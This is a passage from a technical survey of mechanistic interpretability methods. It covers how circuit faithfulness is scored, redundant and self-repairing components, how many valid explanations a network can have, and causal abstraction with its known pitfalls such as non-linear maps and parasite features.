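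Other teams then competed on MIB. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the organisers scored circuit methods by the area under the faithfulness curve across circuit sizes. Combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable. The success of filtering fits with Wu and colleagues' finding that circuits change from one set of prompts to another. But ranking highly is useful only if more faithful circuits are better circuits.

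### When the more faithful circuit does worse

In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits on 14 tasks. Ten tasks used InterpBench networks. The other four used language models with circuits that people had found by hand, for indirect objects, end years, docstrings and acronyms.

Every circuit got two scores, faithfulness and held-out performance. Faithfulness was the negative KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's on 100 validation prompts, so higher was better. Held-out performance was usually how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, but for end years, any year after the start year counted. Held-out performance always used patching from other prompts, while faithfulness used patching, mean ablation or zero ablation. Geng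 and colleagues called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with higher faithfulness had lower held-out performance.

In the small network, for example, the right output at x = 1 is 3. With patching, a circuit of a and b gives 3, and a circuit of c and d gives 2. With zero ablation, the first circuit gives 1 because it loses the constant that c normally adds, while the second still gives 2. The circuit of c and d therefore appears better under zero ablation.

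#### Edited circuits

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues used no search method. They took each known circuit and swapped some of its parts for the same number from outside it. They swapped either a single part or between 5% and 75% of the circuit, with 30 random seeds for each distinct number of swaps. On the four language-model tasks, ranking the edited circuits by faithfulness calculated by patching put 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs in the wrong order.

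Zero ablation was much worse. On the end-year task, it misranked 53.4% of pairs, so choosing the more faithful circuit was worse than choosing at random. In these misranked pairs, the more faithful circuit's held-out performance was 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

#### Circuits from search methods

The second experiment used four search methods with 30 seeds per task and compared circuits from the same method with each other. Edge-SP is a version of Subnetwork Probing that learns masks over edges. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the language-model tasks and the average loss in held-out performance among those pairs, in percentage points.

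| Method | Patching | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Changing the output measure made little difference. With patching, the overall rate on these tasks was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference.

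The losses under patching are small, however. Geng and colleagues patched each of the 100 prompts from three others, so on a task with one answer per prompt, the held-out score comes from 300 answers, and a loss of one percentage point is three answers. They counted every difference above a tiny numerical tolerance, so some misranked pairs were probably about equally good circuits that happened to differ on a few prompts. EAP-IG's circuits averaged 98.1% on indirect objects and 99.7% on end years, so their scores had little room to differ.

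Among the edited circuits for the language-model tasks, 333 of the 2,879 pairs misranked under patching differed by at least five percentage points. A researcher who picked the more faithful circuit in one of those pairs would have lost a noticeable part of the behaviour.

#### Restoring the circuit's surroundings

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Ablation replaces the signals a circuit normally receives from outside it, so a circuit may score well because it works well with the replacements. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a percentage point. They restored the full model's normal signals on some connections outside each circuit and recalculated faithfulness.

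In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one such restoration gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness on both the validation and held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically those into a single node, was enough.

This supports their explanation, since the circuits themselves stayed the same. But they tried up to 50 restorations per pair and counted a pair as a success if any one of them worked. Applying the same procedure to correctly ranked pairs would show whether restoration tends to correct errors or just reverses close rankings. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals may also contain information the circuit could not have calculated itself, so they don't propose restoration as a new way to score circuits.

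#### What counts as the better circuit

The results also depend on accepting held-out performance as the standard. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives 49% and 51%, and another gives 90% and 10%. The first is far closer by KL divergence, but only the second ranks "Mary" first, as the model does. The second isn't obviously a better account of the model.

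Held-out performance is measured with everything outside the circuit patched, so it is nearly another kind of faithfulness. The high error rates for zero ablation show that zero ablation often disagrees with patching, as Miller and colleagues would expect, but they don't show that patching is right.

Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism, as some of their InterpBench results show. In one network, the built-in circuit, which the network was trained to use, gave the full network's answer on 97.8% of held-out prompts, while circuits of the same size from the four search methods averaged between 98.5% and 100%.

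## Do different graphs explain the same behaviour equally well?

More than one circuit may give the network's answers. In the small network, where y = min(1, a + b) + 2c, a graph that keeps only a and fixes every other unit at its x = 0 value gives the right output for both inputs, and so does a graph that keeps only b instead. Both graphs are perfectly faithful, yet they share no unit that varies with the input.

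Any set of units that includes a or b passes this test, so 12 of the 16 possible sets pass. Many of them differ only in unnecessary units such as d. The minimality test would remove those units, but it gives no basis for choosing between a and b.

### Redundant inputs as logic gates

The small network has these alternatives because a and b are redundant. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe combinations of parts as logic gates. Several parts that feed the same later part form an AND gate if the later part needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if each adds its own share.

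All three types of gate occur in the small network. The inner unit p = a + b is an ADDER gate, q = ReLU(a + b − 1) is an AND gate because it is active only when both a and b are, and p − q is an OR gate. The type of gate therefore depends on whether we draw p and q as nodes. It also depends on which input we call clean. If x = 0 is the clean input, the output to preserve is 2, which requires both a and b to stay at 0, so the OR gate becomes an AND gate.

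A perfectly faithful graph needs every edge of each AND and ADDER gate, but any one edge of each OR gate is enough. A network with ten separate two-input OR gates would therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small, perfectly faithful graphs.

Noising one part at a time misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates, so Chen, Yang and colleagues use both. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. This rule can mislabel edges found with ACDC, which keeps one edge of an OR gate even when noising. If ACDC keeps b's edge in the small network, the rule labels a's edge OR and b's edge ADDER, because denoising finds both.

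The labels also assume that parts are either enough or not. If the first term were min(1, 0.7a + 0.7b), removing a at x = 1 would lower the term from 1 to 0.7, and removing both units would lower it to 0. The units would then be partly redundant, which fits none of the three gates.

Searching in both directions had a measurable benefit in GPT-2 small. The combined circuits were about as faithful as noising-only circuits with the same number of edges, but removing them from the model damaged its performance more, as expected if they contain more of the backups. They also varied less between random seeds. For 1,000-edge circuits on the indirect-object task, two noising-only circuits from ACDC differed on about 22 more edges than two combined ones. With Edge Pruning, they differed on about 90 more. The paper acknowledges that equal faithfulness makes it hard to show directly that the combined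 circuits are better.

The gates in the indirect-object circuit suggest that many alternative graphs give the same explanation. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. If a search keeps only one of two heads that do the same job, which one it keeps changes the graph but not the explanation of how the model finds the name.

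### Parts that compensate for others

In an OR gate, b does the same thing whether or not a is working, but in self-repair a later part changes what it does when an earlier one is missing, as the Backup Name Movers do in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training and so might encourage backups.

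Self-repair can make a graph faithful even though it describes something the network doesn't normally do. Suppose a network takes an input x ≥ 0, has two parts, g = x and r = ReLU(x − g), and outputs g + r. On ordinary runs, g supplies the whole output and r is 0. If we keep g and fix r at 0, the output is still x. If we keep r and fix g at 0, r becomes equal to x, so the output is again x. The two graphs are equally faithful, but the graph with r describes how the network would behave after losing g. A contribution graph of the ordinary run would show the difference, because r contributes nothing.

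Later work found compensation in ordinary runs too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. Interventions confirmed that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output.

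A similarity of −0.2 is modest, because only 4% of the squared length of a layer's output points against the previous layer's output. But Patrawala and colleagues also found that layers cancel some directions completely and reinforce others, so they may strongly correct particular features even though the average is small.

Such corrections can make two valid graphs differ. Suppose one layer adds 1 in some direction and the next removes 0.8 in response. A contribution graph shows a large positive edge and a large negative one. If we ablate the first layer and let the second recompute, the total changes by only 0.2, so an intervention graph may leave both layers out. Researchers know little about how much this matters for circuits, because they have studied circuits most closely in GPT-2, one of the two model families without the pattern.

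### Different examples, different circuits

The choice of prompts can also change the graph. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task to test whether circuits depend on how common the words in a prompt are. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, after which the model should repeat the target. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training text and matched the bands for word length. They drew each prompt's words from one band or, in a control condition, from all four. For each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC on three separate sets of prompts per condition.

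The table shows the overlap between pairs of circuits, measured as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It also shows the results of a transfer test. The researchers started from the edges found in all five conditions, added edges from one condition's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model size (parameters) | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on the same condition | Gain on other conditions |
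|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. But in the largest model, even two circuits from the same band shared well under half of their edges, so most of the variation was not due to word frequency. These same-band circuits still performed almost equally well on one another's test prompts.

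The edges added for one condition also helped nearly as much on other conditions as on that one. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look specialised for a band but the differences between them don't correspond to different computations.

The transfer test is probably less strict than described. The paper defines the added edges as those found in only one condition. But the gains on the same condition match the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit, which suggests that the added edges were all the others in that circuit, including those found in two, three or four conditions. It would be less surprising if those edges also helped in other conditions.

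The circuits weren't fully interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the rare-word circuits being larger. The pattern did not hold for a second task, subject-verb agreement.

In another test, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in a different band. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. This result comes from the layer where swapping worked best, which was always in the last fifth or so of the model. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would work no matter how the model had found it.

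A control experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different parts for each rule. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, and edges from one circuit gave no benefit on the other rule. The same procedure can therefore detect a real difference, at least a large one.

The circuits agreed better when compared more coarsely. The edges found in all five conditions retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model, but the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy in the four larger models. The common edges also covered most of the heads one would expect in a copying mechanism, including all 25 heads in the largest model that attended from the last position to the word to be copied.

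Testing whole components instead of individual edges can also hide gaps in a graph. Keeping every edge that left a component in the common graph, instead of only the edges ACDC had selected, raised accuracy by between 22 and 85 percentage points, so the common graph would have looked nearly sufficient in a test of whole components.

These results come from changing the vocabulary while keeping the task the same, so they don't imply that circuits for different sentence structures are equivalent. Wu and colleagues tried to control verb agreement with edges from another sentence and failed, which suggests that some of these circuits are not equivalent.

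### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers can list every circuit in a small enough network, but not in a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to calculate simple logical functions and asked whether only one explanation of each network passes the usual tests. They borrowed this idea from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it.

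Their first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and one output. It calculated exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They tested every subnetwork by removing everything outside it, and found 85 that gave the right answer for every input.

They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. For example, a neuron that calculates x₁ + x₂ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If we count anything above 0 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, but if we count only 2 as "on", it is an AND gate. An interpretation passed if the on/off labels in each layer determined those in the next. In total, 45,543 interpretations passed, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

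They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and searching the network for places where its steps could be located. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

The median number of explanations rose steeply when they repeated the experiment with wider networks.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Explanations starting from circuits | Explanations starting from algorithms |
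|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

None of the networks had exactly one explanation by the circuit-first route. By the algorithm-first route, fewer than 2% did.

The totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, because the search counted every circuit that worked, including those with unnecessary parts. Similarly, 12 sets of units work in the small network, but only two are as small as possible. On the other hand, Méloux and colleagues left out interpretations that spread a gate over several neurons, and they skipped the largest circuits in the experiments behind the table. They also report that more than one candidate remained when they selected for simplicity.

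It is less clear whether these results apply to large networks. A function of two binary inputs has only four cases, so an incorrect interpretation has few chances to fail. Training one network to calculate several functions reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. A language model does far more, which might limit the number of explanations, but having far more parts might increase it.

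Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last layers. They could list these only because they built the network to end in layers of three neurons. The result shows that a harder task and more training data don't remove the alternative circuits, but the part they searched was as small as before. The variation in the Pythia circuits is better evidence about real language models, although it isn't a full count of the working circuits.

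### One explanation, several, or a group

Rival graphs can imply different results for an experiment that nobody has done yet, and the network can give only one of them. This is a good reason to insist on a single explanation. For example, the graph with only a matched every answer, but it wrongly implies that removing a at x = 1 will change y. The graph with only b and a graph that shows a and b as an OR gate both imply the correct result.

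Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter tests of this kind could reduce the number of candidate explanations, such as requiring researchers to show that the parts they leave out have no causal role. But a large model has too many combinations of parts to test, and several candidates might still pass. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Choosing the smallest circuit is a poor substitute, because one extra node is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

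The opposite position is that several explanations are acceptable if each one predicts what the network does or helps people control it. Its main strength is that researchers can check whether a graph meets either goal without knowing whether other graphs also meet it. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

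The comparison makes many circuits look better than they are, because the graph with only a and the graph with only b make different predictions about ablations. Either graph predicts y well enough on ordinary inputs. But someone who used the graph with only a to lower the output would find that switching a off changed nothing. A graph is therefore acceptable only for stated uses, and researchers have to test it on those uses.

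A third approach is to treat equivalent explanations as one. The Pythia results are the best argument for it. Comparing circuits edge by edge would have suggested different mechanisms for common and rare words, but the evidence mostly supports a single mechanism for both. However, it is hard to decide which explanations count as equivalent.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for two models, they create variants of each by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then compare the variants' internal activations, allowing for a linear transformation. If the models share an interpretation, two variants of the same model should be no more alike than variants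 of different models. With two such comparisons per round, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of comparisons in which variants of the same model were closer. If that happens half the time, s/n is 1 and so is the score. If it always happens, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

The score was tested on transformers built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the built-in algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting model and one counting model averaged 0.01. The method can therefore detect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

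On the indirect-object task, earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Pairs of models from the same family scored 0.73 on average in one family and 0.92 in the other, while mixed pairs, with one model from each family, averaged 0.13. Two mixed pairs scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

The method compares models, but the same principle could apply to two graphs of one model. It would depend on both graphs correctly showing which parts can safely change. Someone using the graph that contains only *a* would assume that *b* is free to vary. But setting *b* to 1 gives *y* = 3 on both inputs, so the variant loses the behaviour it was supposed to preserve.

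Combining the graphs from several runs can also hide redundancy. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which is a sensible way to discard edges that ACDC selected by chance. But if three runs on the small network each return either a or b, only one of the two edges will appear in most runs, and the final graph will again omit the other. Keeping every edge found in any run could preserve both, but in a real model it would also keep edges selected by chance.

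## When is a dependency graph a causal account?

An edge in a dependency graph can stand for any of four claims about two parts of a network:

- Covariation: their activations vary together over many inputs.
- Contribution: the earlier part supplied a share of the later part's value on one run.
- Effect: setting the earlier part to a particular value changes the later part.
- Function: a stated formula gives the later part's value from the earlier part and its other inputs.

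Specifying a function is the strongest of these claims. If we know the formula for every part, we can calculate the result of any intervention and, given a set of inputs, the contributions and covariation. We can't recover the formulas from any of the other claims. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function that calculates its value from other variables.

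| Kind of graph | What its edges support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation and implication graphs | covariation | two parts can share a cause without affecting each other |
| Regression on earlier parts | covariation, allowing for the other parts | it can't separate parts that always agree |
| Sensitivity graphs | effect of a very small change | saturation can hide the effect of a larger one |
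| Contribution graphs | contribution | the amount depends on the rule for dividing credit |
| Attribution graphs with transcoders | contribution in a substitute model | the network may calculate the same output differently |
| Patching graphs | effect | the effect depends on the replacement value |
| Edge attribution patching | estimated effect | the estimate can be wrong |
| Causal model matched to the network | function | the match may be spurious |

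A graph of effects is a partial causal account, because it covers only the changes that someone tested. A graph of covariation isn't a causal account, although Hu and Tian claimed that their implications between neurons were one. A contribution describes a real step in the calculation but may not explain why the model produced this output rather than another. For example, UNPACK gave much of the credit to heads in GPT-2's first layer, but those heads contributed about as much on prompts without the task.

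### Causes in the network and in the world

Suppose a network forecasts rain from a barometer reading. If we lower the reading, the forecast changes, so the reading is a cause inside the network. But changing the reading doesn't affect whether it rains. Similarly, NeurFlow's experiments showed that an image classifier uses petals to recognise bees, but petals don't determine whether an insect is a bee.

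Causes inside a neural network are unusually easy to study. Geiger and colleagues point out that a network is a closed system in which researchers can observe and change everything, so it has no hidden variables, which are the usual obstacle to finding causes. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, add that we know this system perfectly, but as a program trained for some task rather than as an approximation to the truth about the world. The task may have nothing to do with causes.

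People can confuse the two kinds of cause even when they explain a prediction by its inputs alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two ways to calculate what a model would predict if it had only some of its inputs. The conditional method fills in the missing inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones, while the interventional method takes them from a reference set regardless of the known ones.

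Suppose the forecasting network has a second input that always equals the barometer reading but doesn't affect the output. The output is 1 when the pressure is low, which happens on half of all days, and 0 otherwise. If we know only that the second input is low, the conditional way gives an expected output of 1, because the barometer must be low too. The interventional way gives 1/2, the same as if we knew nothing. So only the conditional way gives the second input credit.

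The conditional answer is correct about the data and the interventional answer about the network. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two are guaranteed to agree only if the inputs are independent of one another. They also warn that attributions give information about causes only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions.

### Causes that a single change misses

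Most intervention tests use the standard of counterfactual dependence, under which one thing caused another if the second would have been different without the first. In 2024 Aaron Mueller raised two objections to this standard, and the small network illustrates both.

One objection is that this standard misses causes in cases of overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce an effect. At x = 1, for example, y stays at 3 if we turn off a or b alone, so neither unit counts as a cause. We can see the redundancy from the formula min(1, a + b) without a search.

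The other objection is that dependence doesn't always carry through a chain. In the small network at x = 1, the inner unit p depends on a, and y depends on p. But y doesn't depend on a, because turning off a also lowers the other inner unit, q, and the two changes cancel. So every edge on a path can pass its test even though the path carries no influence from one end to the other. Kwon and colleagues test each edge by how much removing one neuron lowers the activation of the next, so their concept circuits could include such paths. Wang and colleagues' path patching is safer because it measures every change at the model's output, but a path's presence in the graph still doesn't guarantee that it carries an influence.

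### Pieces of the weights as nodes

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried to get closer to the network's own calculation by using pieces of its weights as nodes. They write each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σᵢ Uᵢ Vᵢᵀ,

so that its output for a list of activations h is

W h ≈ Σᵢ (Vᵢ · h) Uᵢ.

Each piece reads from one direction in the activations, Vᵢ, and writes to another, Uᵢ. A table can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate calculations on concepts in superposition.

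Researchers train the pieces to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is on each input, from 0 to 1. Removing the unnecessary pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, should not change the model's output. An adversarial search tests this by looking for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

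Removing all the unnecessary pieces at once would be too weak a test. Two pieces could cancel each other, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it. Worse, someone could invent a separate piece for each training example that reproduced the model's output on that example. Those pieces would pass this test without explaining how the model works.

We can apply the same rule to the small network at x = 1 by treating the weights from a, b, c and d to the output as four pieces. The method would correctly count c as necessary and d as unnecessary. The importance values of a and b must add up to at least 1. The training penalty is the sum of all the importance values, each raised to a power, which was 0.3 in the example below. Together, a and b add 1 to the penalty if a alone is fully necessary, and about 1.62 if each is half necessary. So the method would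 favour choosing one of them, and nothing in the network determines which.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It produced 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. An average of 205 were necessary at each token position. The adversary could still do a lot of damage with enough search steps. The KL divergence from the original model rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40.2 after 320.

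An edge from a source piece s to a target piece t has the weight

(∂aₜ/∂aₛ)* × aₛ × gₛ.

Here aₛ and aₜ are what the two pieces read from the activations, and gₛ is the source's importance. The star means the gradient excludes routes through other pieces. The formula is again gradient times activation, multiplied by the importance.

Bushnaq and colleagues' first example is "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The graph has 150 pieces. Its strongest path starts at "princess" and passes through pieces in the first MLP layer. One of these is active on female names and other text about women, but also in unrelated contexts. Attention in the last layer then carries the information to the position of "lost". When they removed the last piece on this path from the full model, the model's top prediction became "his".

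The probability of "her" rose to 1.000 when only the graph's pieces were kept, but fell to 0.443 when an adversary chose how much of the other pieces to put back. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the graph still misses some of the calculation. Graphs that they pruned without an adversary were much smaller and often came near 100% accuracy, far better than the model itself. They take this as a sign that many published circuits, which nobody tested against an adversary, make the mechanism look simpler than it is.

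### Strengths without functions

Bushnaq and colleagues also criticise their own attribution graphs as incomplete explanations. The edges give the strength of each influence but not the function that combines them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

Three possible formulas for y show how much information is missing. The table gives the credit that integrated gradients assigns at x = 1, using a baseline with all units at 0.

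| Formula for y | Credit to a, b and c | y at x = 0 and x = 1 | y at x = 1 with a turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) + 2c | 1/2, 1/2, 2 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| (a + b)/2 + 2c | 1/2, 1/2, 2 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| ab + 2c | 1/2, 1/2, 2 | 2, 3 | 2 |

All three would produce the same graph and the same outputs, but removing a would affect each one differently, because a and b form an OR gate in the first, an ADDER gate in the second and an AND gate in the third.

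Saturation can also make the strengths too small, for instance when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one position.

Bushnaq and colleagues use attribution graphs anyway because the graphs give a basic picture of how information flows through the model on one run, and because other researchers have found them useful for this purpose with transcoders. The team hopes to replace the edges with functions later. A preliminary analysis suggested that the pieces may combine in simpler ways than in the worst case, but the team calls this analysis far from definitive.

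The criticism applies less to attribution graphs built from transcoders. In those graphs every route between two features is linear, so dividing an edge's value by its source feature's activation gives the weight. Someone who also knew the features' thresholds could recalculate much of the graph after a change. But the result would describe the substitute model, with attention frozen and inactive features left out.

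### Matching a causal model to a network

Causal abstraction starts with functions that specify how variables depend on one another. In Geiger and colleagues' 2021 version, researchers write a simple causal model that might explain the network, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and check whether the model and the network respond alike to matching interventions.

Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The causal model first calculates S = x + y and then outputs S + z. To test whether a group of neurons holds S, they run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), but give those neurons the values they had on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6). This is called an interchange intervention. In the causal model, S becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If the neurons hold S, the network's output should also be 12. The match is exact if the network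 and the causal model give the same output for every pair of base and source inputs.

An interchange intervention is a form of patching in which the causal model predicts a particular output for each patch. The network's output must match that prediction, not just change.

One possible causal model for the small network is V = X, Y = V + 2. With base x = 1 and source x = 0, V becomes 0 and the model predicts Y = 2. If the base and source are swapped, it predicts Y = 3.

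| Units matched to V | Base 1, source 0 (should be 2) | Base 0, source 1 (should be 3) | Share of all four pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 75% |
| a and b | 2 | 3 | 100% |
| c | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| d | 3 | 2 | 50% |

The last column includes the two pairs in which base and source are the same, where every match succeeds. A unit with no effect on the output therefore still scores 50%.

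The test rejects *a* alone as the place where the network holds *V*, but accepts *a* and *b* together. It also rejects *d*, which a probe would accept. A probe is a classifier trained to read information from activations, and it could recover *x* from *d* perfectly. Geiger and colleagues criticise probes for this reason. They object to attribution scores because a single number per part doesn't show what information the part holds or what it combines with.

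A successful match between a model and a network supports claims only about the interventions it covers. The model Y = V + 2 correctly predicts what happens when we change a and b together, but it has no variable for a alone. A more detailed model, with A = X, B = X and Y = min(1, A + B) + 2, also matches the network and covers both joint changes and changes to a alone. The two models don't conflict, but controlling the network through a alone requires the detailed one.

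Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on networks trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, using sentences such as "every silly professor sells not every book". A network based on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time and partly matched a causal model that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An older type of network was right 46% of the time and didn't match that model. The BERT network's partial match is a plausible reason for its higher accuracy, but it leaves some of the network's calculation unexplained.

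Lorenz and Tull point out that causal abstraction usually requires only that interventions have matching results. They define a stricter version, in which each function in the causal model must also correspond to an identifiable part of the network's calculation. They leave open how often the usual examples would meet this condition.

### When any network matches any algorithm

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers of the same length. They swap some of these numbers between runs and convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search trains the map so that the network's outputs after the swaps agree with the causal model. The original version allowed only rotations, which choose new axes for the activations.

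One test case is a network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that a rotation was enough to find variables for the intermediate answers in a trained network, whereas matching those answers directly to groups of neurons had failed.

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't restrict the map to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction, every network matches every algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

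1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as all texts do.
2. Each layer's activations contain enough information to identify the input.
3. For every possible output, some activations at each layer would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to have a place for each variable of the algorithm, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can use the activations to identify the base and source inputs and compute what the algorithm would output after the swap. It can then set the activations so that the rest of the network produces that output. Because the map itself computes the algorithm, we learn nothing about the network from the match. The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding, and the third seems to hold in practice for language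 models.

The theorem guarantees only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find them. In the equality task, linear maps matched the expected algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. With a flexible non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even for a network with random weights.

They also tried to match Pythia language models to a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task, with one variable for the order in which the names appear. The match was perfect in untrained models of every size. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a non-linear map with eight layers scored close to 100% throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end of this model's training.

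These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A match is possible even when the network does not solve the task, because the score counts only outputs after a swap, and training has made the map produce the right ones. The map cannot have merely memorised its training examples, because Sutter and colleagues measured the scores on other examples.

A high score is therefore informative only if the map is limited, but a limit can make the map miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and know of no principled way to choose the limit. Comparing with an untrained network is a useful check, because a map that scores as well there hasn't found anything that the trained network learned.

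### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't guarantee a genuine match either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". They imagine adding a neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior doesn't change. Yet a linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb, so that swapping in the subject's gender from another sentence changes "is" to "are". They call such a false variable a parasite feature.

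We can show the trick in the small network by adding a second input, w, letting d copy w instead of x, and keeping x at 0. Then y is 2 for either value of w. We then map the pair (a, d) to (a − d, d) and swap only the second number between runs. With w = 0 in the base run and w = 1 in the source run, the swap raises d from 0 to 1 but keeps a − d at 0, so a must also rise to 1, and y rises to 3. The swap makes w appear to control y, although d has no connection to y.

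Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever three conditions hold. One direction in the activations must separate two classes of input, such as male and female subjects. Moving the activations far enough along another direction must change the answer. Each class must also be compact enough that the map can amplify the difference between the classes without letting differences within a class change the answer.

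Suppose the classes are at least 2 apart along the separating direction, the activations lie at most 3 from zero along the steering direction, and the answer is certain beyond 1 on either side. Crossing from one side to the other can take a move of 3 + 1 = 4, so the map must amplify the separation by 4/2 = 2. If members of a class differ by up to 0.5, swapping one for another can cause a move of 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the activations must start more than 1 beyond the point where the answer becomes certain. All these conditions can hold even if the network doesn't connect the two directions.

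Each map in the experiments was a rotation followed by a linear function of two of the resulting numbers, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, such a map made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The example is harmless because nobody would seriously propose this rule for English.

The second example is more worrying because researchers had proposed that the variable was real. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might use a variable for whether to carry a 1. Copying this variable's value from "18 and 11", which has no carry, into "27 and 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations hadn't found such a variable, but the more flexible map did.

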